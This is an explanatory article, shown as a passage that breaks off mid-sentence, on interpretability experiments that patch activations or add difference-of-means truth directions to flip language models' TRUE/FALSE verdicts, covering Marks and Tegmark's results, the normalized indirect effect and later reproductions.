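# Flipping a language model's true/false judgments by adding or patching truth directions

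## The experiment: statements, activations and verdicts

A large language model asked whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." is true will usually answer FALSE. Researchers can switch that answer to TRUE by changing some of the numbers the model computes while it reads the statement, leaving the statement, the question and the model's weights as they were. A change in the opposite direction can make the model answer FALSE for a true statement.

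The experiments belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They test whether a model internally represents whether a statement is true and uses that representation when it answers, which its outputs alone cannot show. The central experiments come from *The Geometry of Truth*, which Marks and Tegmark released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2024. The first version used LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and the published version used its successor, LLaMA-2.

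### From a sentence to a verdict

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The city of Chicago is in Canada." comes to about eight of them, counting the full stop. Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers (5,120 of them in LLaMA-13B), and the layers of the model update that vector one after another. The usual name for the running vector is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

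$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{output of layer } l$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer removes it. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because a researcher can add a vector to it just as the layers do.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. The second part, a small neural network called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. In the models discussed here, information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "Chicago" cannot depend on the country that comes later. "Canada" is the first token at which the model could have combined the city and the country.

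Marks and Tegmark take their activations (the values in the residual stream) from the closing punctuation, partly because a statement's truth value can change until the sentence ends. For example, "Seventy-five is larger than seventy-eight" is true if one stops at the second "seventy" and false once "eight" is added. They had also noticed that end-of-sentence punctuation often attends strongly to the word "not", so they suspected that the model sometimes stores information about the whole sentence there, including its truth value. Activations at the last word were also less convenient, because statements about cities cluster there by country and not by truth.

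After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last token of the text into a probability for every possible next token. To obtain a verdict, one writes a prompt whose natural continuation is TRUE or FALSE. With statements about cities it could look like this:

> The city of Lima is in Peru. This statement is: TRUE
> The city of Oslo is in Kenya. This statement is: FALSE
> The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:

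The solved examples at the top show the model what the task is, a technique called few-shot prompting. In their experiments with added vectors, Marks and Tegmark used five solved examples about Spanish vocabulary and put each test statement on the sixth line. They subtracted the probability of FALSE from the probability of TRUE, so a positive difference means the verdict leans towards TRUE. With no intervention, LLaMA-13B averaged −0.45 on false statements and +0.55 on true ones. Both averages have the right sign by a good margin, but many individual verdicts could still be wrong.

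A verdict depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) asked an older model, OPT-6.7b, directly whether statements were true, and its accuracy was at most 52%. With solved examples in the prompt, it averaged only about 54%. Marks and Tegmark got better results with prompting, but these varied so much with the choice of examples that they reported the best of five random prompts as their baseline.

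### Probes and truth directions

Before anyone tried to change verdicts, researchers tried to read truth off the activations. The standard tool is a linear probe. One runs many statements with known labels through the model, saves the activation $x$ of each at a chosen token and layer, and fits a simple classifier to them:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector with the same number of entries as $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that $p(x)$ serves as the probability that the statement is true. The further an activation lies along $\theta$, the higher this probability. A vector like $\theta$ is called a truth direction because the model's representations of true and false statements differ along it. One can get it from the weights of a logistic regression, or by subtracting the mean activation of the false statements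 from the mean activation of the true ones. The two methods generally give different vectors.

The claim that a truth direction exists is substantive. It is an instance of the idea, described in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), that high-level concepts correspond to directions in some representation space.

An early search for such a direction did without labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions and completed each one both ways, with "Yes" and with "No". One of the two completions has to be true and the other false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a probe that respects this, by minimising the average over all pairs of

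$$[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the activations for the two completions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Beforehand, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations and the mean of all the "No" activations, since otherwise the probe could simply learn which word came last. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. More suggestive was a test with misleading prompts, full of questions with wrong answers. These cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model's activations held steady at around 83%.

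In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used supervised learning. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Their network is nonlinear, with three hidden layers, so it doesn't provide a single direction to add to the residual stream. It is still used as a probe, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses a version of it to compare statements with transformed versions of themselves.

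Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in 2023 that the early probes had trouble with negation. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and CCS had similar trouble. This is a weakness because a probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements.

### From reading activations to changing them

The problem with negation is part of a more general one. A probe's accuracy measures a correlation, and it can mislead in two ways.

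The probe may be detecting something other than truth. Suppose the model represents how strongly a city and a country are associated. In sentences such as "The city of Beijing is in China", the association is stronger when the sentence is true, so a probe that reads only the association will score very well. If "not" is added to every sentence, the same probe will label true sentences false and false ones true. Marks and Tegmark suspected a confounding feature of this kind in their own data.

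Alternatively, the probe may read truth correctly from information that the model doesn't use when it answers, since activations hold a great deal that never reaches the output. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations and the accuracy of the model's own answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such disagreements and found that probes and direct questions sometimes do better on different sets of inputs. Even higher probe accuracy would not help determine whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

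What can help is to change the activation and watch the verdict. There are two main ways to do so:

- **Patching** takes the new activation from another run of the model. One runs the model on a true statement and saves the activation at some token and layer, then runs it on a false statement and overwrites the activation at the corresponding place with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there.
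- **Addition** uses a fixed vector. At chosen tokens and a chosen layer, one replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha\theta$, where $\theta$ is a truth direction and $\alpha$ sets how far to push. Subtracting $\alpha\theta$ pushes the other way.

In both cases the prompt and the model's weights stay the same, so any difference in the verdict must come from the changed activations. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The model may not use the information the probe detects, but it may also represent the same information elsewhere, or the change to the activations may have been too small.

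Li and colleagues made an early attempt at this with truth in June 2023. Their method finds the attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention part) whose activations best predict truthful answers, then shifts those heads' outputs along a truthful direction at every step as the model writes. They tried several ways of choosing the direction. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

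That is a large effect, but it is hard to say exactly what changed. The benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answers in its own words, and a second model grades the answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark also scores how informative an answer is. Li and colleagues found that pushing harder for truthfulness made the model somewhat less helpful. A higher score could therefore reflect better use of facts, more caution, or both. A one-word verdict on a plain statement leaves much less room for this ambiguity, and later in 2023 Marks and Tegmark built their experiments around such statements.

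### The curated statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for the model to be likely to know whether they are true. Each of their curated datasets uses one template on one subject. These are the six basic ones:

| Dataset | Statements | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 1,496 | The city of Baghdad is in China. | FALSE |
| neg_cities | 1,496 | The city of Paris is not in France. | FALSE |
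| sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | FALSE |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 354 | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | TRUE |
| larger_than | 1,980 | Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one. | FALSE |
| smaller_than | 1,980 | Fifty-eight is smaller than sixty-one. | TRUE |

For their statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark started from a list of places with more than 500,000 inhabitants and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. They made one true and one false statement about each remaining city, with the false one naming the wrong country. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so "China" ends about as many false sentences as true ones. If they had drawn them evenly from the list, a sentence ending in "China" would usually have been true, because China has many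 large cities, and a probe could have done well using the country alone.

They paired half the Spanish words with their correct English translations and the other half with random English words from the same dataset. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then manually deleted words with several possible translations. The number statements cover every ordered pair of different numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten. They kept the range narrow because LLaMA-13B also represents how large numbers are, and over a wider range that variation would have obscured the difference between true and false in their plots.

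The two negated datasets come from inserting "not" into existing statements, which reverses every label while changing very little else. They matter a good deal for the argument. Any feature that tracks whether Paris and France belong together goes with truth in cities and against it in neg_cities, so the pair can expose a probe that reads association. Negation also pulls truth apart from plausibility. After the words "China is not a country in", the continuation that LLaMA-13B considers most likely is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. (A further dataset, "likely", contains no factual claims and isolates plausibility more directly.)

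Other statements join two claims about cities with "and" or "or". In the "and" version, each claim is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, so that both are true half the time and the dataset stays balanced.

Simple, unambiguous statements make a flipped verdict easier to interpret. Marks and Tegmark also adapted less tidy collections from other researchers as harder tests, and one of these labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which depends on whether "vegetable" is meant in the botanical or the culinary sense. If an intervention flipped the model's verdict on that sentence, nobody could tell whether it had moved the model away from the truth or from one sense of "vegetable" to the other. A statement about whether Chicago is in Canada doesn't have this ambiguity. However, a result on curated statements covers only curated statements, and the claims that people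 would most like to check in practice are rarely this clear.

### What "true" covers

In these experiments, "true" applies only to declarative factual statements, and a statement is true if things are as it describes them. Marks and Tegmark list several related notions that they exclude.

Answering a question correctly is different from making a true statement. "What country is Paris in? France" is a good answer, but it has no truth value under their definition because it isn't a statement. Much of the earlier work, including TruthfulQA, was about answers of this kind, and Li and colleagues said that their benchmark captures only one aspect of truth-telling, avoiding common misconceptions. Following instructions is also different from making a true statement. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and writes that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed its instructions, but the sentence is still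 false.

The experiment also doesn't measure honesty, which depends on whether speakers believe what they assert. Someone who says "I like that plan" without meaning it is being deceptive, and no fact about the plan would show it. In the verdict prompt, the model labels a sentence about Chicago that somebody else supplied, rather than asserting it. Measuring honesty takes a different set-up. For instance, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes by checking that its answers stay consistent across related questions, and then looks for lies.

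The labels also allow only two cases, true and false. Some statements are neither, or concern things the model has no information about, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither". The curated datasets leave such statements out.

A harder limitation is that the statements are so simple. Almost everyone who has an opinion on whether Chicago is in Canada is right. The true statements in these datasets are therefore also widely believed, uncontroversial and acceptable to educated people, and Marks and Tegmark say they do not try to distinguish between these properties. A direction that separates true statements from false ones here might equally well separate what most people believe from what they don't.

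## Swapping activations from a true statement into a false one

### The Chicago and Toronto prompts

Marks and Tegmark used patching to narrow down where in LLaMA-2-13B to look for a truth direction before estimating one. The model has 40 layers, with an activation for every token at each layer, so even a short statement has hundreds of possible locations.

The experiment needs two prompts. The first opens with two solved examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan (TRUE) and one placing Hanoi in Poland (FALSE), and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second prompt is the same except that "Toronto" replaces "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. Marks and Tegmark then took these steps:

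1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save (or "cache") the residual-stream activation at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one token and one layer overwrite the activation with the one saved from the same place in the Toronto run. Later computations use the new value.
3. At the end of the prompt, record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).
4. Start again from an unmodified Chicago run and do the same for another token or layer.

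There are about nine tokens from the city name to the final colon, so a full map of LLaMA-2-13B takes around 360 runs. Swapping activations at tokens before the city name changes nothing, because those activations are identical in the two runs.

The quantity in step 3 is zero when the model gives TRUE and FALSE equal probability, and each increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of TRUE's probability to FALSE's by about 2.7. For example, if the model gave TRUE 10% and FALSE 80%, the quantity would be about −2.1. A swap that brought both to 45% would raise it to 0. This change wouldn't show up in a count of flipped verdicts, because the model still wouldn't favor TRUE.

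### Three groups of positions

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of positions where a swap moves the verdict towards TRUE.

One is at the city name, where the activations probably represent Chicago or Toronto. Swapping them works, as expected, because replacing the vector for "Chicago" with the vector for "Toronto" before the first layer is equivalent to editing the prompt. The effect fades in later layers, once the activations at later tokens already contain the relevant information from the city's position.

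Another group is at the final position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted these activations directly into next-token predictions, the top candidates were words like "true" and "TRUE", so this group encodes the answer. Some of the effect is again guaranteed, because the model computes its answer from the last layer's activation at this position, so swapping that activation must reproduce the answer from the Toronto run.

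The remaining group lies between these two, over the last word of the statement and its closing punctuation. It is the most interesting of the three because nothing guarantees an effect there. The effect fits Marks and Tegmark's hypothesis that the model stores a statement's truth value there. They took the activations for their probes from the group's last layer, layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B.

The map alone doesn't establish that hypothesis. Suppose the full stop held a copy of the city's name, and a later layer compared that name with "Canada". Swapping the activation at the full stop would still flip the verdict, even though that activation contained nothing about truth. Patching finds places that hold information relevant to the verdict, but other experiments are needed to work out what that information is.

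The middle group also varies with model size. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B gather information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation. LLaMA-2-70B does so for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a position found in one model or dataset will work in another.

### The same swap in newer models

Marks and Tegmark describe their experiment with a single pair of prompts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, averaged over many pairs, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. A typical pair is "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", which differ only in the city. Averaging requires the tokens to line up, so they kept statements with the same token pattern, such as a three-token city followed by a one-token country. That left 238 pairs about cities for Llama and 229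 for Mistral, but only 25 and 11 for Spanish translations. Each prompt included four solved examples, two true and two false.

Swaps had an effect at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token. This resembles the earlier map, except that no effect appears at the closing full stop. The full stop may still have had a smaller effect that isn't visible in the plots, because Du and colleagues rescaled the averages and set everything in the lower half of the range to zero.

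Du and colleagues mainly asked whether post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the map. It hardly does. Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and assistant versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or more. When they patched activations from one version into the other, those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones, which the base model presumably can't use.

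In one of their results, a fine-tuned Mistral model did so badly on negated Spanish translations that it gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on *false* statements. The resulting map is misleading because almost any swap seems to succeed, even when the swapped activations are irrelevant.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this by keeping only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly. They studied small logic puzzles in two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both prompts in a pair define C as "not A or not B" and ask for its value. In one prompt, A is true and B is false, so C is true. In the other, A and B are both true, so C is false. Of 20,000 such pairs, 15,087 remained after filtering for Qwen3-8B and 7,022 for Mistral.

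The truth values here come from the prompt rather than the model's knowledge of the world, but the pattern is similar. In Qwen3-8B, swaps had their effect at the changed fact in early layers, at the end of the logical expression in middle layers, and at the end of the query in late layers. When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, swapping activations at the end of the expression had no effect, because the model hadn't yet processed the fact that differed.

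Punctuation seems to be the least dependable place to intervene. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short reasoning problems. They replaced the activation at a single full stop, such as the one after "Dave is nice", with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the swap produced the answer that fits the transplanted sentence about 60% of the time at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. The swap also worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2, but had a negligible effect at every layer in Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how much text each model can handle, or to Gemma having been distilled from a larger model, but they didn't test either idea.

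The best layers vary too. Du and colleagues used their maps to choose layers in Llama-3.1-8B, estimating a truth direction at layer 12 and intervening at layers 8 to 12. Layer 12 of 32 is just over a third of the way through the model, as is layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B. However, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that interventions along a single direction in Qwen and Gemma models became effective only around 60–75% of the way through. Those interventions used directions trained separately at each layer, over the last five tokens, so the method may account for some of the difference.

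### What a full swap brings with it

A swap that flips the verdict copies whatever the model represents about truth at that place into the false statement, along with everything else that differs between the two activations. The Toronto activation may contain the city's name, its size, its province, and how closely the model associates it with Canada. Any of these, alone or in combination, could have caused the new verdict.

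Choosing better pairs helps only up to a point. Du and colleagues matched the two statements in length and wording, but turning a simple factual statement from false to true still requires changing a word, which also changes what the statement says.

A narrower swap exchanges only part of the activation. Let $v$ be a direction in activation space with length 1. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $v$. The narrower swap replaces that one quantity in the false statement's activation:

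$$h' = h_{\text{false}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{true}} - v \cdot h_{\text{false}})\,v$$

The new activation matches the true statement's along $v$ and the false statement's in every direction perpendicular to $v$. If $v$ is the truth direction and the city's identity is encoded perpendicular to it, the model should process the sentence as one about Chicago that is marked true.

The result depends on the choice of $v$. If $v$ pointed straight from $h_{\text{false}}$ to $h_{\text{true}}$, the formula would reproduce the full swap, including the city. Researchers therefore have to estimate $v$ from many other statements, and even then it may include some of the information they want to exclude.

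Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how much the choice of direction matters. They applied this formula to years of birth in Llama-2-7B, swapping one component between, say, a person born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with no intervention and 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to change the answer. A direction from ordinary least-squares regression left the error at 13.7, even though it predicted birth years from the activations better than any other direction they tried. Penalising large weights in the regression gave a direction that reduced the error to 7.1.

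A one-direction swap can fail because $v$ is wrong, even when the model uses the information. It can also succeed through a mechanism the model wouldn't normally use, because the swap may combine values that never occur together in ordinary text. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying only values that occurred in the activations of real prompts.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared full and partial interventions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using cause-and-effect questions with prompts that contradict common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. For 42 questions that the model got wrong, they replaced the activation at the last token in layer 27 with the one from a matched question that agrees with common sense. This full swap corrected 57.1% of the answers, far more than either of two controls, one that took the activation from a random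 donor and one that put the question's own activation back.

The figure is easy to overrate because there were only two possible answers and the model had started with the wrong one every time, so any disturbance that flipped the answer counted as a correction. Qwen2.5-7B also has only 28 layers, so a full swap at layer 27 comes close to pasting in the other question's answer. In a separate test, Ding and Zhang changed only the component along one direction, by up to two standard deviations, and accuracy changed by at most 0.025. They report no detectable effect at their sample size, which is weaker than evidence of no effect.

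### From patching to addition

Patching and addition are connected in a simple way, although they look like different kinds of experiment. Patching requires a true partner for each false statement, while addition uses one fixed vector for all of them.

Take $N$ pairs, each with one true and one false statement, and write $d_i$ for the difference between the two activations in pair $i$. A full swap adds exactly this difference to the false statement's activation:

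$$h_{\text{false},i} + d_i = h_{\text{true},i}$$

Now average the differences over all the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{true},i} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{false},i} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

On average, a full swap shifts a false statement's activation by the difference-of-means direction $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean activations of the true and false statements. Adding $\theta$ to a false statement's activation is equivalent to patching it with this average shift instead of the shift from its own swap.

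In a simplified example, activations have only two coordinates, one for truth and one for the city. The difference is (4, 3) in the first pair and (2, −3) in the second, so the average is (3, 0). The city coordinate cancels because it rose by 3 in one pair and fell by 3 in the other, while the truth coordinate rose in both.

The one-direction swap fits in as well. If $v$ is $\theta$ scaled to length 1, the swap moves the first activation by 4 along the truth coordinate and the second by 2, which again averages 3. All three interventions make the same average displacement, and they differ in how much they adapt to each pair:

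| Intervention | Added to the false statement's activation | What varies between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full swap | $d_i$ | Direction and size |
| Swap along $v$ | $(v \cdot d_i)\,v$ | Size only |
| Addition | $\theta$ | Nothing |

Two interventions that shift activations by the same average amount may change the verdict by different average amounts, because the later layers are nonlinear. For example, pushing two statements by 3 each may have more or less effect than pushing one by 4 and the other by 2. So even after calculating how addition changes the activations, we still have to run the model to see how its answers change.

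How much cancels depends on how well the dataset balances the true and false statements. Which true statement is paired with which false one doesn't affect $\theta$, since shuffling the pairs leaves both means unchanged. In the cities dataset, every city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the contribution of the city's name alone should largely cancel, and the countries nearly balance too. If all the false statements were about Asian cities and all the true ones about European cities, $\theta$ would include the difference between Asia and Europe.

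Averaging also can't remove a feature that differs in the same way in nearly every pair, such as how strongly the city and country are associated. If the model represents this feature, $\theta$ will include it. Adding the negated statements to the dataset counteracts this, because the difference has the opposite sign in those pairs.

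## Adding a truth direction: the procedure and the size of the effect

Because addition uses one fixed vector, a researcher can estimate it from statements on one subject and use it to change the model's verdicts on another. In their main experiment, Marks and Tegmark estimated a truth direction from statements about cities, then added it while the model judged Spanish translations.

### The procedure

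For LLaMA-2-13B and the difference-of-means direction, the false→true intervention goes as follows:

1. Run each training statement through the model on its own, with no solved examples before it. Save the residual-stream activation at the closing punctuation in layer 15, the last layer of the middle group that patching had found.
2. Compute the difference-of-means direction, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, from these activations.
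3. Scale the resulting direction by the rule given below, and call the scaled vector θ.
4. Put a false test statement on the last line of a prompt with solved examples and run the model. As it runs, add θ to the residual stream at the tokens that close the statement, in every layer of the middle group.
5. At the end of the prompt, record P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Repeat this for every false statement in the test dataset and take the average.

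The true→false intervention starts from true statements and subtracts θ in step 4.

The text in step 1 includes no request to judge whether the statement is true, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to represent the words TRUE and FALSE. This makes it less likely that θ is simply a direction for one of those words.

### How far to push

A probe's weight vector settles which way to push, but its length depends on the method of fitting and has no obvious meaning for an intervention. Marks and Tegmark chose the length of θ so that

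$$p(\mu^- + \theta) = p(\mu^+)$$

where $p$ is the probe and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two means from step 2. In other words, the probe gives the average false statement plus θ the same score as the average true statement.

It is easy to solve for the length. Write $w$ for the probe's weight vector and let $\theta = cw$. Since σ always increases and the constant $b$ appears on both sides, the rule reduces to $w \cdot (\mu^- + cw) = w \cdot \mu^+$, which gives

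$$c = \frac{w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)}{w \cdot w}$$

For the difference-of-means direction, $w$ is already $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, so $c = 1$. For a probe that points in a different direction, θ is the component of the mean difference along $w$, which is shorter than the full difference. For example, if the mean difference is (4, 3), with length 5, and the probe's weights point along the first coordinate, then θ = (4, 0), with length 4.

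The rule therefore adds a longer vector for the difference of means than for any other direction from the same data, which matters when comparing methods. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) avoids this by scaling every direction to the distance between the two means.

The rule also describes a single addition, but the experiment adds θ at every layer in a group. In LLaMA-13B, the middle group covers layers 7 to 13, so each chosen token receives θ seven times. The earlier additions persist in the residual stream, so by layer 13 the activation has moved by 7θ, plus any change the intervening layers made in response. Unless those layers cancel most of this shift, the average false statement ends up well past the average true one.

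Marks and Tegmark also tried intervening on layer 10 alone, multiplying θ by a factor α and searching for the value with the largest effect. The best choices for this direction in LLaMA-13B were 15θ for false→true and 9θ for true→false. They say α compensates for changing only one layer when several may encode truth, and for using a direction that only partly lines up with the one the model uses. If the second reason applies, a large α is a sign that θ is a poor estimate of the model's direction.

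### The normalized indirect effect

A raw change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) is hard to compare between models, because some models separate true and false statements much more sharply than others before anyone intervenes. The normalized indirect effect divides the change by that original separation. Write PD for the average probability difference, with + for true statements, − for false ones and an asterisk for the value after the intervention. The two versions are

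$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-} \qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that, with no intervention, true statements average +0.80 and false ones −0.60, so the gap between them is 1.40. After the addition of θ, the false statements average +0.59. They have moved by 1.19, so

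$$\text{NIE} = \frac{0.59 - (-0.60)}{0.80 - (-0.60)} = \frac{1.19}{1.40} = 0.85$$

If subtracting θ took the true statements from +0.80 to −0.56, the true→false NIE would be 1.36/1.40, or 0.97.

An NIE of 0 means the average didn't move, and a negative value means it moved the wrong way. An NIE of 1 means the altered false statements get the same average as genuine true ones. The NIE can also exceed 1. Marks and Tegmark found a true→false NIE of 1.41 in LLaMA-13B. The starting gap in that model was 1.00, so subtracting θ took the average for true statements from +0.55 to about −0.86. They describe this as a change from TRUE with probability 77% to FALSE with probability 92%. On average, the model favored FALSE more strongly for the altered true statements than for statements that really were false.

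An NIE above 1 isn't necessarily better than an NIE of 1. If the aim is to make a true statement look like an ordinary false one, 1.41 overshoots. The NIE also has a maximum, because PD always stays between −1 and 1. In the made-up example, the false→true NIE can't exceed 1.60/1.40, or about 1.14.

Values near 0.5 are easy to misread. An NIE of 0.5 puts the average halfway between the two starting points, which is +0.10 in the example, or 55% TRUE and 45% FALSE if the model gives no probability to any other word. The NIE at which the average changes sign depends on where the average started, and here it is 0.43 for false→true and 0.57 for true→false. An NIE of 0.5 would therefore leave the average slightly on the TRUE side for both false and true statements.

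An intervention that only destroys information can also produce such values. Suppose adding and subtracting θ both leave the model unable to tell true statements from false ones, so every statement ends at a PD of 0. The two NIEs would then be 0.43 and 0.57, which add up to 1. The sum would also be 1 if every statement ended at some other shared PD. A sum well above 1 therefore shows that the interventions did more than erase the difference between true and false statements.

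An NIE also can't tell us how many verdicts changed. Take four false statements that all start at −0.60:

| Values after addition | Average | NIE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, +0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 100% |
| +0.80, +0.80, −0.60, −0.60 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0% |

The first two cases have the same NIE, though twice as many verdicts flip in one as in the other. The third has an NIE only slightly lower, but no verdicts flip. In real data, the averages group statements by label, so a false statement that the model already judged TRUE still counts towards PD⁻, even though it has no FALSE verdict to flip.

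### The founding result

Marks and Tegmark estimated the direction from cities and neg_cities together, 2,992 statements in all, and tested it on the 354 Spanish translations in sp_en_trans. These are the NIEs for the difference-of-means direction in the published paper:

| Model | false→true | true→false |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In both models, one fixed vector moved the average judgment of false statements most of the way to that of true statements, and vice versa. The two NIEs add up to 1.82 in one model and 1.76 in the other. A sum of 1 would mean the vector only erased the difference between the two averages, so here it largely reversed that difference. A logistic-regression direction from the same statements had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2-13B.

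The result is striking because the training statements are about cities and contain no Spanish vocabulary, and their templates are also worded differently. If the direction represented cities, countries or the pairing of the two, there would be no obvious reason for it to change the model's judgment of whether "uno" means "floor". The length of θ also transfers, even though the scaling rule set it using the distance between true and false statements about cities, which may differ from the distance between true and false translations.

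Later work on flipping verdicts starts from this result, which covers only two models from one family, judging short translations after a fixed set of solved examples. The NIEs are also averages, so the vector could work on nearly every translation, or very strongly on some and hardly at all on others.

### The Murano reproduction

In August 2026, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues repeated the LLaMA-2-13B experiment in their paper *MURANO*. Murano is an open-source framework for building interpretability experiments from reusable steps, and the truth-direction study was one of two published studies the team used to try it out.

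They computed the difference of means from the activations at each statement's final token in layer 14. They added or subtracted this difference, unscaled, at the two token positions around the final full stop in each of layers 8 to 14, so each run applied the same vector fourteen times. The NIE was 0.88 for false→true and 0.98 for true→false, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97.

The differences of 0.03 and 0.01 are small. Marks and Tegmark's own figure changed by a similar amount, from 0.95 in an earlier version of their paper to 0.97 in the published one. Layer 14 also differs from the layer 15 mentioned in the published paper. This could be a real difference in set-up, or the layers could just be numbered from 0 in one case and from 1 in the other.

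The reproduction makes it unlikely that the effect comes from a bug in one research group's code, and it shows that the experiment is described fully enough for others to carry it out. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced the intervention for only one training set, one kind of direction, one test dataset and one model. They kept the prompts, data split and intervention settings fixed and say they did not systematically test other choices, so their result doesn't show whether the NIE would stay near 0.9 with different solved examples in the prompt. The reproduction also doesn't make any particular explanation of the effect more likely.

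Their probe accuracies matched the original less well. The largest difference over 24 comparisons was 10.5 percentage points, so something in the two pipelines must differ. The close match between the NIEs suggests that the intervention isn't very sensitive to that difference. Marks and Tegmark's public code repository, *geometry of truth*, includes the script for the interventions, so further variations should be fairly easy to try.

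### Other measures of the effect

Researchers who came later often chose other measures, and their numbers can't be compared directly with an NIE.

The most intuitive measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that switch in either direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, estimated a difference-of-means direction on 80% of each dataset and measured the flip rate when they applied it to the remaining 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the prompt contained only the claim, every answer switched on seven of eight datasets and 71% switched on the other. In Qwen3-4B, the rate ranged from 45% to 100%.

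These are best cases, because Adarsh and colleagues tried various layers and strengths and reported the combination that switched the most answers for each model and dataset. If an intervention scrambled the activations so badly that the model picked one of the two answers at random, about half of the answers would still switch. A flip rate of 45% is therefore close to what scrambling would produce, while 100% is far above it. Flip rates also count a verdict that barely switches the same as one that goes from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.

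Changes in log-probability pick up shifts that flip nothing. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used 1,024 factual questions with known answers. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

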